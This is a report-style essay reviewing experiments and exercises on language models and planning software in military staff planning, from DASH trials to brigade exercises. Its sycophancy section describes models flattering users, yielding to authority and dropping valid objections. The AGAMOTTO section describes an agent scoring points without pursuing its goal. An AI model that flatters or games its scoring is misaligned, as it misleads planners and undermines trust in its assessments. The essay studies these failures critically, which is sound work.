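Zhi and colleagues asked each person to defend a single decision, but a military staff also has to come up with several plans and choose among them. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested when a model helps most with that kind of work. They asked 148 three-person teams of students at a Chinese university to design products that combined two everyday things, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent fifteen minutes searching for ideas, fifteen selecting and developing the best ones, and ten on a final review. Four experts rated the proposals, mainly for originality, without knowing which teams had used AI.

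Teams that had a language model only during the search scored 4.88 on average, and teams with no model scored 4.39. Teams that had the same model for the same length of time during selection scored 4.52, not detectably better than teams with no model. The difference between having the model during the search and having it during selection was 0.62 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Teams that had the model throughout did about as well as those that had it only during the search.

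The platform's logs offer a possible explanation. Teams with early access had written down about twenty ideas by the end of the search and submitted about three proposals, while teams without a model had written down four ideas. Teams that got the model only at the selection stage tended to reopen the search. They used 29 per cent of their queries in that stage to ask for new options, compared with 11 per cent for teams that had the model from the start. Teams also scrutinised late ideas less. About 10 per cent of what the model produced during selection went into the final submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 4 per cent of what it produced during the search.

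In the MDMP, this would mean asking the model for options during course of action development, before the planning wargame. If an officer asks for another option after the wargame, the staff may adopt a plan it has not tested. But a plan is harder to judge than a product idea. These teams could discard weak ideas within minutes, while the river brigade would need about an hour to wargame one plan against one enemy option. The brigade would have to reject most of the model's suggestions after a quick look, and the experiment does not show how well officers could do that. The experts also agreed only modestly in their ratings, and they were judging creativity rather than whether a plan would survive an enemy.

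Zhi and colleagues' advice to start alone fits with this if officers read the order and write down their own plans, then ask the model for more before choosing one. Writing first might also preserve the officers' own ideas. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, teams with early access to a model wrote down an average of 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without a model. Neither experiment tested this sequence.

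Some of the teams with early access also saw a warning after every reply, telling them that the AI might be wrong and encouraging them to discuss its ideas. The share of their submissions that closely matched the model's text fell from 65 to 47 per cent, but the experts did not rate their work any higher. Ten leading language models scored the same proposals and gave teams with early and late access about the same marks. A headquarters that uses a model to grade its plans might therefore not notice that it had consulted its assistant too late.

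### Cadets and other trained people

The best evidence on how military training affects reliance on machines comes from Kahn and colleagues, who compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

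The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate for both.

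According to the paper, cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent. These figures probably overstate how much either group distrusted the machine. Each person saw five easy pictures, with AI advice in four of the nine equally likely conditions, so we would expect about 1,560 trials with advice on these pictures from the public and 524 from the cadets. The paper counts 1,592 and 516, which are close to those totals, so it seems to include trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right, received correct advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected it.

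The experiment does not show how time pressure affects soldiers, because everyone had only seven or ten seconds per picture and the paper reports no separate effect of the time limit. Nor can the experiment establish that training explains the cadets' better judgement. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent. They also took part in 2025, whereas the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets are the Army's future officers, but they have not yet run a staff, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with mid-career officers.

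Experience seems to help in other fields, but not enough to make checks unnecessary. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring, tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time, and online participants did so about 75 per cent of the time. Among the pathologists, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

### Making people answer first

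Some of the alien doctors had to answer before seeing the advice. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a deliberate interruption that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first. In a headquarters, having section chiefs write down their preferred plans before anyone opens the model's draft would also count.

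Earlier research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026) supports the method for single decisions. Making people commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the AI's advice to them. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This could seriously limit how much explanations help in planning. An officer can quickly check a model's claim about the division's order if the model cites the paragraph. But if the model explains why the enemy will cross at the bridges, checking the explanation may mean repeating much of the terrain analysis.

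Cognitive forcing does not always work. The same review describes an experiment in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" that doctors develop when they see too many warnings. The measures that reduce overreliance most also tend to frustrate people most. An exhausted staff could easily turn a required first answer into a formality, for example by having every section chief write "defend at the bridges".

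A headquarters could reduce the burden by requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's advice only where this is likely to help. Swaroop and colleagues divided players under time pressure by how much they over-relied on the AI. Among those who over-relied more, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. The other players were about as accurate, and faster, when they got the advice immediately. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. But players who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten too, which suggests that a staff could use training exercises to identify who benefits from answering first. It could then reserve the requirement for hard, important questions, much as the TADMUS quick test reserves deliberation for serious and unfamiliar problems.

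### Models that agree with the user

Writing down an answer first creates a new problem if the officer then shows it to the language model, because models tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this sycophancy, and *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) attributes it to training that rewards models for replies users like. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic.

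*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026, on decisions where the user already leaned towards one option. Every model gave more considerations supporting that option than opposing it, though the tendency had not grown over time. Some of this agreement may be reasonable, since people often have good reasons for their leanings. But a staff that asks for criticism and gets mostly support may conclude that its plan has withstood criticism.

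*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic on subjective questions than on factual ones, and more inclined to agree with an authority than with an ordinary user. Both conditions apply when a model is asked whether the commander's plan is the best one, so sycophancy may be especially severe in planning. Having the model reason in writing before answering reduced sycophancy, but in some cases it wrote a coherent, one-sided argument that ignored the trade-offs. An officer checking the reasoning for bias might find such an argument convincing.

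The way a staff presents a plan can also affect how a model judges it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in reply than when they judged both arguments together. Models were also more likely to give way when the user gave detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion was wrong. A planner who disputes a model's objections may therefore persuade it to drop them even if the plan is unsound. A staff can partly avoid this by starting a new conversation, presenting two plans together, and leaving out who wrote them and which one the commander prefers.

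*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with simulated users. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made seven significantly more likely to be cold or paternalistic towards users. The conversations were not about military plans, but a model instructed to find fault with plans might similarly object to sound ones. Staff would then spend time answering false objections, which could cancel out the benefit of catching more flaws. A headquarters could test for this by giving the model sound plans and plans with known flaws, then counting the flaws it finds and the false objections it raises.

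### A language model as the dissenter

A language model assigned to disagree may be less useful than a sincere dissenter, as human devil's advocates were in Nemeth's experiments. However, it can follow the discussion continuously and object when everyone starts to agree.

In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang, Ming Yin and others tried a language model as devil's advocate in groups making decisions with help from AI. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues included a devil's advocate in a broader experiment with 138 groups of three strangers. Each group discussed by text chat which of three candidates to hire for a university post. The task was a hidden profile, like Bowman's drug problem, so the members had to combine what each of them knew.

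A system based on GPT-5 monitored the chat and could step in when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or make the case for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The system did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not simply supply the answer. Fifteen of 46 groups (33 per cent) chose the right candidate without the system, compared with 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with it. The result was the same whether the system wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

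This is encouraging for staffs because the model helped without knowing more than the people did. But the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate, since the groups also received summaries and prompts. The gain is also hard to interpret because a group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some groups, the model may have helped persuade the last doubter rather than find the right answer. Córdova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a model got groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

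Each group member's information initially pointed to a different candidate, which gave the groups a reason to talk that a hurried staff may lack. Officers who have all read the same polished draft may agree from the start, and a system that waits for disagreement to fade would then have less disagreement to track.

A machine dissenter could be more useful in groups where members differ in rank. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that a language model playing devil's advocate made disagreeing feel less lonely. Another thought that if the decision would be the same either way, the group might as well save its energy and skip the AI. These are individual comments, not measured effects. Still, King saw intelligence officers give in to operations officers in wargames, and an objection from a model could give a junior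 officer an opening to say more. This would work best if nobody had told the model whose plan it was criticising, because models tend to agree with authority.

### Larger plans and higher stakes

Few of these experiments involve a plan that people then carry out. Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, studied three software teams at a digital agency that each built the same web page for a client. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the planning for one team, and a second team planned without AI. The third started from the model's draft plan and list of risks, but had to hold a session to look for risks the model had missed.

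| Who planned | Planning time | Risks identified in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.4 hours | 4 of 11 |
| People alone | 4.5 hours | 11 of 14 |
| Model, then people | 1.8 hours | 13 of 15 |

The model working alone missed an incompatibility between two pieces of software, and the team had to spend 7.2 hours on repairs. The team that planned without AI had foreseen the problem and spent 1.5 hours checking for it. The third team found about the same share of the risks as the team without AI, in less than half the planning time. It achieved the combination of speed and scrutiny that promoters of staff assistants hope for by using part of the saved time for a compulsory search for flaws.

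This evidence is weak, however. Only one team used each method, so differences between the teams could explain the results. Caraeni and colleagues also designed the third method after seeing what had gone wrong with the other two. And a web page has no opponent looking for risks the team overlooked.

The low stakes of most experiments could also make people look more careless than officers would be. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often. They were also more likely to override it, which improved their accuracy. But they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people who had no AI advice. In mission analysis, this could lead an officer to record a model's guess about a river's depth as a fact rather than an assumption. The experiment cannot show how officers would behave when lives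 depend on the answer, or when they have barely slept for two days.

Officers may also find it hard to learn from experience when to trust an assistant. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval game in which 26 players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI advised them on attack and another on defence, and they had thirty seconds for each decision. The effects of a decision became clear only later in the game. After a bad result, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

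A brigade may wait days to learn whether its plan was sound, and by then dozens of other decisions will have affected the result. Its officers would probably learn more from exercises in which the organizers plant errors in the model's advice and reveal them soon after the staff accepts or rejects them.

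## Timed trials of machine-made plans

Since 2025 the US Air Force has timed serving officers against planning software, on problems much closer to their real work than most laboratory tasks. The software was far faster, and in one trial the best tool also produced many more workable plans. The lessons for a planning staff depend on how the judges defined a workable plan.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

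The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of short experiments in Las Vegas with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In both experiments described here, six companies and one military team supplied the software.

DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, covered the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. The developers watched crews work without help, then had two weeks to build their tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options as human teams, with about the same accuracy.

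Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force was more reserved in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that operators took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten, not all of them viable. He gave the example of a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud cover. He also thought two weeks was too short to build in enough checks.

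Claude's account is compatible with the official one, because some of the operators' options may also have been unviable. The department also reported that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Programmers can often fix such a fault quickly, but only after somebody has noticed it.

In DASH-3, that September, tools and people had to produce whole courses of action for problems ranging from the familiar, such as planning an airstrike, to the more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The best tool scored 97 per cent, and the software could produce a plan in under a minute.

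Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained some of this gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Everyone worked from about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents and unclassified stand-ins for real performance data. People forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools retained all of it. The developers of the winning tool had also reworked the briefing pack so their software could read it properly.

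These conditions favoured the machines, but a staff in a real crisis may well be tired and have to plan with equipment it hardly knows. The trial is good evidence that software can help such a staff produce a first draft, but weaker evidence that it would help a brigade staff with twelve hours and a familiar task.

MASH, a follow-up in May 2026, combined target identification, weapon matching and plan generation. An Air Force captain said his team could now finish five or six tasks an hour instead of one, according to *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The article includes no measure of decision quality.

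### Who judged the plans

Breaking Defense attributes the grading of the DASH-3 plans to the Air Force. Neither it nor Henley reports what made a plan viable, how many plans the graders saw, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

It is also unclear which tools used language models. Henley discusses the risk of false statements from such models, and Ohlund said his team had not observed any, but neither account describes any tool's design. Conventional software can match weapons to targets and calculate fuel and routes too, so the 97 per cent can't be treated as a score for language models. Current models may do better or worse on the same problems.

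The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. Choosing the winner after the trial makes it look better than it is, because luck has usually raised its score. If seven equally good tools each had an 80 per cent chance of getting any plan right, and each produced twenty plans, the top score would average about 91 per cent. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent, and the winning company's work on the data is a good explanation for its lead. But a headquarters that buys one of the other tools should not expect 97 per cent.

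An experiment from the early 2000s made a more careful comparison. Alexander Kott and colleagues tested CADET, their planning program, which turned a broad course of action into a detailed schedule of tasks. Army officers graded its schedules and those of human staffs, all in the same format. The grades were about equal, though CADET took minutes and the staffs took hours. CADET did this twenty years before DASH and without a language model. But people had already chosen the course of action, so the experiment didn't test whether a machine could choose the right one.

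### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent

Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning prototype for the Pentagon, uses language models, which Microsoft supplies according to DefenseScoop (2025). Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an eBook, advertises a 36 per cent cut in strategic and operational planning time.

The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, makes the narrower claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality, in independent tests by "a leading defense research organization". It does not name the organisation, give the number of teams or explain how quality was judged. Without the organisation's own report, the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim about its product.

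Cutting the time for mission analysis by 36 per cent would shorten planning as a whole by much less. The river brigade spends about four of its twelve planning hours on receipt of mission and mission analysis. Cutting 36 per cent from those four hours would save almost an hour and a half, or about 12 per cent of the total. The whole process would be 36 per cent shorter only if every other step were shortened by as much. The proportions may differ in the much larger headquarters Thunderforge is meant for, but the same reasoning applies.

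Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) argues that agents could make it easier to test a plan when time is short, which is a better argument for Thunderforge than the time it saves on mission analysis. Wargaming and simulation, the paper argues, are often among the first things a staff abandons in a crisis, because specialists need days or weeks to model a battle. Agents could set up the simulations, run them, study the results and rerun them under different conditions.

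Thunderforge is also meant to include agents that criticise plans and point out weaknesses that planners have missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reposts an article from IEEE Spectrum. A test of mission analysis can't show what share of flaws these agents catch, because measuring that requires plans with planted flaws.

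Scale AI acknowledges that its systems could do harm even when their answers are correct, by making recommendations that "compress deliberation or redirect attention". It has left the operational evidence to later papers.

### An assistant that took up attention

Someone still has to read a plan produced in seconds, often while other things are happening. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the simulation company CAE and Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, studied this problem. Ten CAE employees with no military experience guarded a simulated industrial site, dealing with intruders, attacks, false alarms and other hazards. They had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

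The assistant used three OpenAI models, all now old. One wrote an overall plan at the start, another suggested the next step as events unfolded, and the third answered questions. Each participant played with and without the assistant, in quiet periods with five threats and busy periods with fourteen.

| | Quiet, no assistant | Quiet, with assistant | Busy, no assistant | Busy, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
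| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |
| Workload score | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |
| Trust in the assistant | – | 70 | – | 52.5 |

In the busy periods, people investigated about two fewer of the fourteen threats with the assistant than without it. The other differences in the table could be due to chance, although participants reported feeling more rushed with the assistant. They trusted it less when they were busy, which is when a staff would most want help.

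Eye-tracking suggests that participants missed threats because they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant instead of the simulation. They had to read its advice in full sentences in a separate window, and they asked it only around one substantial question per session.

Most of the suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, who did not formally measure their accuracy. But the assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. It also told a participant that more armed units were available when there was only one. It had no access to the units' positions, so it could not identify the unit closest to a threat.

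A better model and a map-based display might remove much of this disadvantage. The participants were also new to the task, which was simple enough that they may not have needed advice. The results are therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff would perform with a current system. But they show that an assistant can give mostly sensible advice without improving the performance of the people it advises. Scoring only the machine's plans, as in the published DASH-3 results, would not reveal this.

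### High scores without victory

AGAMOTTO, a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, is meant to help small-unit leaders test their plans and find better ones. It uses reinforcement learning, not a language model. The program tries many actions in a simulation and repeats those that earn points. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes tests in which a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size near a mock village.

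Corbett allowed six hours for training on a desktop computer, about as long as a small unit might have for planning. All five versions of the program finished training within four hours, but none met the standard for success. With three of them, including the highest-scoring one, the squad neither killed nor lost anyone.

The scoring rules could explain this. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each enemy killed, or about 9.5 in all. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned only 0.002, but a run could last 5,000 decisions, so a squad could in principle earn up to 10 points by approaching without fighting. Corbett gives a more general explanation, that the program settled too early on a mediocre way of acting and stopped finding better ones.

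Corbett proposes to start training from the leader's plan, which should help the program find good actions sooner. This is untested, and it could lead the program to explore mainly variations on that plan. AGAMOTTO can also play out a leader's plan to estimate how long a march will take or at what range fighting will start. That works for a single squad on a set route, but the simulated soldiers cannot take cover inside buildings, scout ahead or call for artillery. Corbett has yet to compare the tool with people planning unaided.

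### What "viable" leaves out

A plan can score well on viability without serving the commander's aim, just as Corbett's program earned points for something other than what its leader wanted. In the river example, the brigade's plan to blow both bridges is viable if the engineers have enough explosive, the charges will be ready in time and the troops can withdraw safely. But if the division means to counterattack over those bridges two days later, carrying out the plan would ruin the operation. DASH-3 participants received a statement of the commander's intent, so the graders may have checked plans against it, but they could not have found out whether that intent was right, because it was part of the problem they had set.

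Graders can also miss a false assumption if they share it. The DASH-3 briefing pack included the chances of each missile or jammer defeating a given target. If one of those numbers was wrong, a plan that relied on it could still get full marks. The DASH-3 simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH-2, so people introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. The best tool's score is therefore little help in judging whether the tool would handle the cloud problem that Claude described.

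A real enemy also reacts, so a jammer's chance of working may be 80 per cent on the first day and much lower once the enemy has changed frequencies. The published accounts of DASH-3 do not mention an opposing team that looked for ways to beat the plans. Without such a team, a predictable plan can score as well as one that would surprise the enemy, or better if it is simpler to carry out.

A staff deciding how long to review a plan should therefore not take 97 per cent viability to mean a 3 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The tool's plans are mostly free of the kinds of flaw that the graders looked for, but they may have others, and a staff pleased with the score may look less carefully for them. Ohlund said that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

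Few public tests fill these gaps. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, the Washington think tank CSIS counted 8,208 studies in 2025 that tested language models against benchmarks. Only about 2 per cent of such work concerned defence, and most of that dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

### Choosing among 6,000 options

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 16 hours to read one tool's solutions. Choosing is now the slow part of the work, and if a crew had to settle all 20 problems within that hour, a person or a program would have to discard nearly all the options unread.

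More options can still lead to a better choice. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* cites research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis that found more information improves decisions only up to a point. Software can keep people below that point by ranking the options and showing only the top few. The decision then depends heavily on how good the ranking is.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose plans have true values that average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. The software estimates each plan's value with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. The staff picks the plan with the highest estimate.

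| Number of options | Estimated value of the top plan | True value of the top plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 56 |
| 300 | 91 | 70 |

With 300 options, the staff gets a plan worth 70 on average, compared with 56 when there are only three, but the software overrates the plan by about 20 points instead of 6. A plan reaches the top of a long list partly because it is good and partly because the software overrated it. A commander who sees a score of 91 may think the plan needs no further testing, although that score is less reliable than the score of a plan chosen from three.

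The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the errors are random. A program that ignores cloud will overrate every infrared weapon on a cloudy day, so those weapons will tend to rank highest. If the program wrongly treats the river as too deep for tanks, all 300 plans will leave the same bank exposed, and generating another 300 won't help. Testing the options in a simulator won't reveal the error if the simulator uses the same information about the river.

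Before anyone reads the list, staff can use ordinary software to remove plans that break fixed rules about range, fuel or weather, then group those that differ only in detail, such as which tanker refuels a bomber. Doctrine requires courses of action to be recognisably different, so 300 options may come down to four or five. The river brigade has time to wargame at most four. Officers should also check a few rejected plans, because a faulty rule may have removed the best one.

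Ohlund sees another use for the long list. A bomber may have several routes to its target, each needing different support, and a commander who has kept them all can switch when the situation changes. This is an advantage over a staff that has to start again after losing a tanker. But a reserve option may stop being viable within hours, so the software has to keep checking each one. It also has to show the staff what has changed, or an officer will be choosing a new plan in a hurry without knowing why the old one ranked higher.

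## What happened when staffs planned with language models

Army and Marine Corps staffs have also used language models in exercises lasting from a few hours to two weeks. The Air Force's DASH trials timed tools on separate problems, while accounts of these exercises describe how officers used the hours they saved and whether anyone questioned the models' output. This evidence is rougher because nearly all of it comes from officers and instructors writing about their own unit or class, usually with enthusiasm, and few had a comparable group working without the tools.

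### A brigade at Fort Polk

In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fought a mock battle at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Each staff section had built its own language model assistant from Army doctrine and the division's formats. Three captains on the staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, describe the planning in Modern War Institute's *Artificial Staff, Human Command*. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, staying within the one-third rule. The captains think this is much faster than most brigades manage at a training centre, but they give no comparison figures.

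When the division's order arrived, an assistant extracted the tasks, limits and deadlines, and the staff sent the battalions a warning order within an hour. Another assistant drafted the mission analysis for officers to correct. The officers then built the courses of action by hand, standing at a map with the commander. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defence into a headset for twenty minutes while the intelligence and artillery officers added detail. Half an hour later, an assistant had written a first draft of the order from the transcript.

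The officers made the plan before the assistant wrote it up, so the write-up could not anchor their choice. The assistant may still have influenced that choice through its draft of the mission analysis. If that draft had left out a task and nobody had noticed, the officers would have planned without accounting for it.

The brigade's leaders give different reasons for keeping the model out of course of action development. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The captains argue that the commander and staff should decide where to mass forces and how much risk to take, however good the tools are. Connecting a model to good terrain software could therefore resolve Bell's objection, but not the captains'.

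In a transcript published by Wright (2026) as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, Bell also told the reporters how the staff used the saved time. The staff averaged a little over four hours on each planning wargame, about 18 per cent of a 23-hour planning cycle, and had time to play out several branch plans. The Army's rule of thumb gives 30 to 35 per cent, or seven to eight hours, to the wargame, comparison and approval together, so four hours for the wargame looks like a normal share. It is also much better than in Garcia's study, where most staffs held no wargame. Bell said the tools allowed more time for wargaming, but gave no figure for the brigade's earlier wargames.

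The battalions gained even more. Bell said that brigades at Fort Polk usually publish their defence order at about the time the enemy's reconnaissance sets out, and that his brigade had its order ready 72 hours earlier. If that order took the usual 23 hours to write, the brigade used only about a quarter of the time available before the reconnaissance began. The battalions put in every planned obstacle, held rehearsals, and then added more obstacles.

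The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. But the brigade also brought more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, and the enemy never found its command posts, so the defence might have held without the language models.

### Hard questions and caught errors

The brigade also used a model to challenge its plan. The executive officer asked an assistant for pointed questions and took them into the meeting where the staff sections coordinate their parts of the plan. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack got through the enemy's obstacles thirty minutes early. Bell called this red teaming, and DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* describes it as poking holes in the courses of action.

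This is an easy way to fill a gap, since Oren found that the Army has few trained red teamers and places them mainly in higher headquarters. Models are also better suited to producing questions than verdicts. A sycophantic model is likely to say yes when asked whether a plan is sound, but it can produce a question about early success in the breach without judging the plan, and the question makes the artillery officer think. However, neither Bell nor the captains mention a plan that changed because of one of these questions, so we don't know whether the questions exposed any serious flaws.

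According to the captains, the assistants' drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, and control measures (the named lines and points that units use to coordinate) that did not exist in the original order. Some calculated movement times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. An error of that size could mean the river brigade's armoured battalion reached the southern crossing after the enemy had already crossed.

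Section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline rather than luck. They may be right, but they could list only the errors that somebody noticed, and we can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many were missed. The listed errors are the kind that an officer can find by comparing the draft with the division's order or by redoing a sum. None is a false assumption about the enemy, perhaps because the assistants made no such mistakes or because nobody recognised them.

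Other output was probably much harder to check. Over ten days, drones and their operators sent the brigade's intelligence section more than 25,000 reports, or over 100 an hour, which is more than any staff could read. An assistant processed them all. Bell did not describe how the section checked the resulting picture of the enemy, though much of the later planning must have depended on it.

Conditions were also easier than in war. The captains point out that their tools ran on an unclassified network with a working connection. An enemy who jams the connection could leave a staff planning by hand, with less practice than before. Bell had prepared his infantry for a similar problem by making units do their first live-fire runs without digital systems. The captains want staffs to rehearse planning without the tools.

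### Two episodes at the Army War College

On 18 July 2025, a team of officers on a course for theatre army staffs at the US Army War College played a game set in the Pacific, with Scale AI's Donovan running GPT-4o on a classified network. After an earlier test of Donovan, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team turned to it first for solutions as soon as the rules allowed.

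Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it and took thirty minutes to realise it would not work. Even then, one member defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

They describe the episode as both anchoring and automation bias. The team was anchored when it developed the first plan it saw instead of looking for others. The member who spoke up showed automation bias by trusting the recommendation after colleagues had found what was wrong with it. Before working on the plan, an officer could have dealt with both problems by adding up the ships, aircraft and supplies it needed and comparing them with what the force had.

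Teams also waste half an hour on bad ideas of their own, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how a team without Donovan performed in the same game. They call their evidence anecdotal, and the model is long out of date. But the deference in the remark about the machine does not depend much on the model's quality, and a better model might make such deference more common because its advice would usually be right.

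The other episode took place on 1 July, in an exercise for Army strategists. Students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had not simply followed it. But the lead facilitator noticed that Taiwan never came up during the exercise, either in the students' discussion or in the model's output. The facilitator had seen the same omission in other classes since Taiwan became less prominent in the news.

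Wilcox and Metcalf blame a basic limit of language models. They argue that a program trained on existing text can't infer something that no document suggests, and Taiwan appeared in neither the scenario nor the students' papers. They call such inference abductive reasoning and consider it essential to command.

A newer test gives this view only partial support. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models the documents for ten invented crises and asked each for a mission analysis. The best model met 62 per cent of the 1,257 requirements that experts had written for a good analysis. On average, models made 58 per cent of the points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that they had to infer. Current models therefore do reach some conclusions that no document contains. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which has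 little reason to make language models look worse at planning than they are. The team did not test human staffs, who might miss just as much.

About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions and under 2 per cent were wrong or unsupported statements, though more than a quarter could not be classified. In each analysis, the models also made three to five of the specific mistakes that the experts had listed in advance. The omissions are a serious problem for review, because an officer who checks a draft line by line will not find a missing subject such as Taiwan. That kind of check will find the errors that the Fort Polk captains listed, which were all things an assistant had written.

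The students could reason abductively and missed it too, so the episode is better evidence that a staff and a model working from the same papers can overlook the same thing. The person who found it was outside the group and had watched other classes.

### Mission analysis with two people instead of fourteen

Most of the published exercises come from the Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which trains majors for staff work. In one, fourteen students did a mission analysis by hand in about five hours, while two others built a set of AI assistants and used them to produce a competing briefing in two hours. The larger group spent about 70 officer-hours on the work, and the pair spent four.

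Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) rated the language model's briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the human staff's, or 90 per cent without the slides that needed maps and diagrams. The score measures resemblance more than quality, because full marks required an exact match with the human staff's products and even a better answer would have lost marks.

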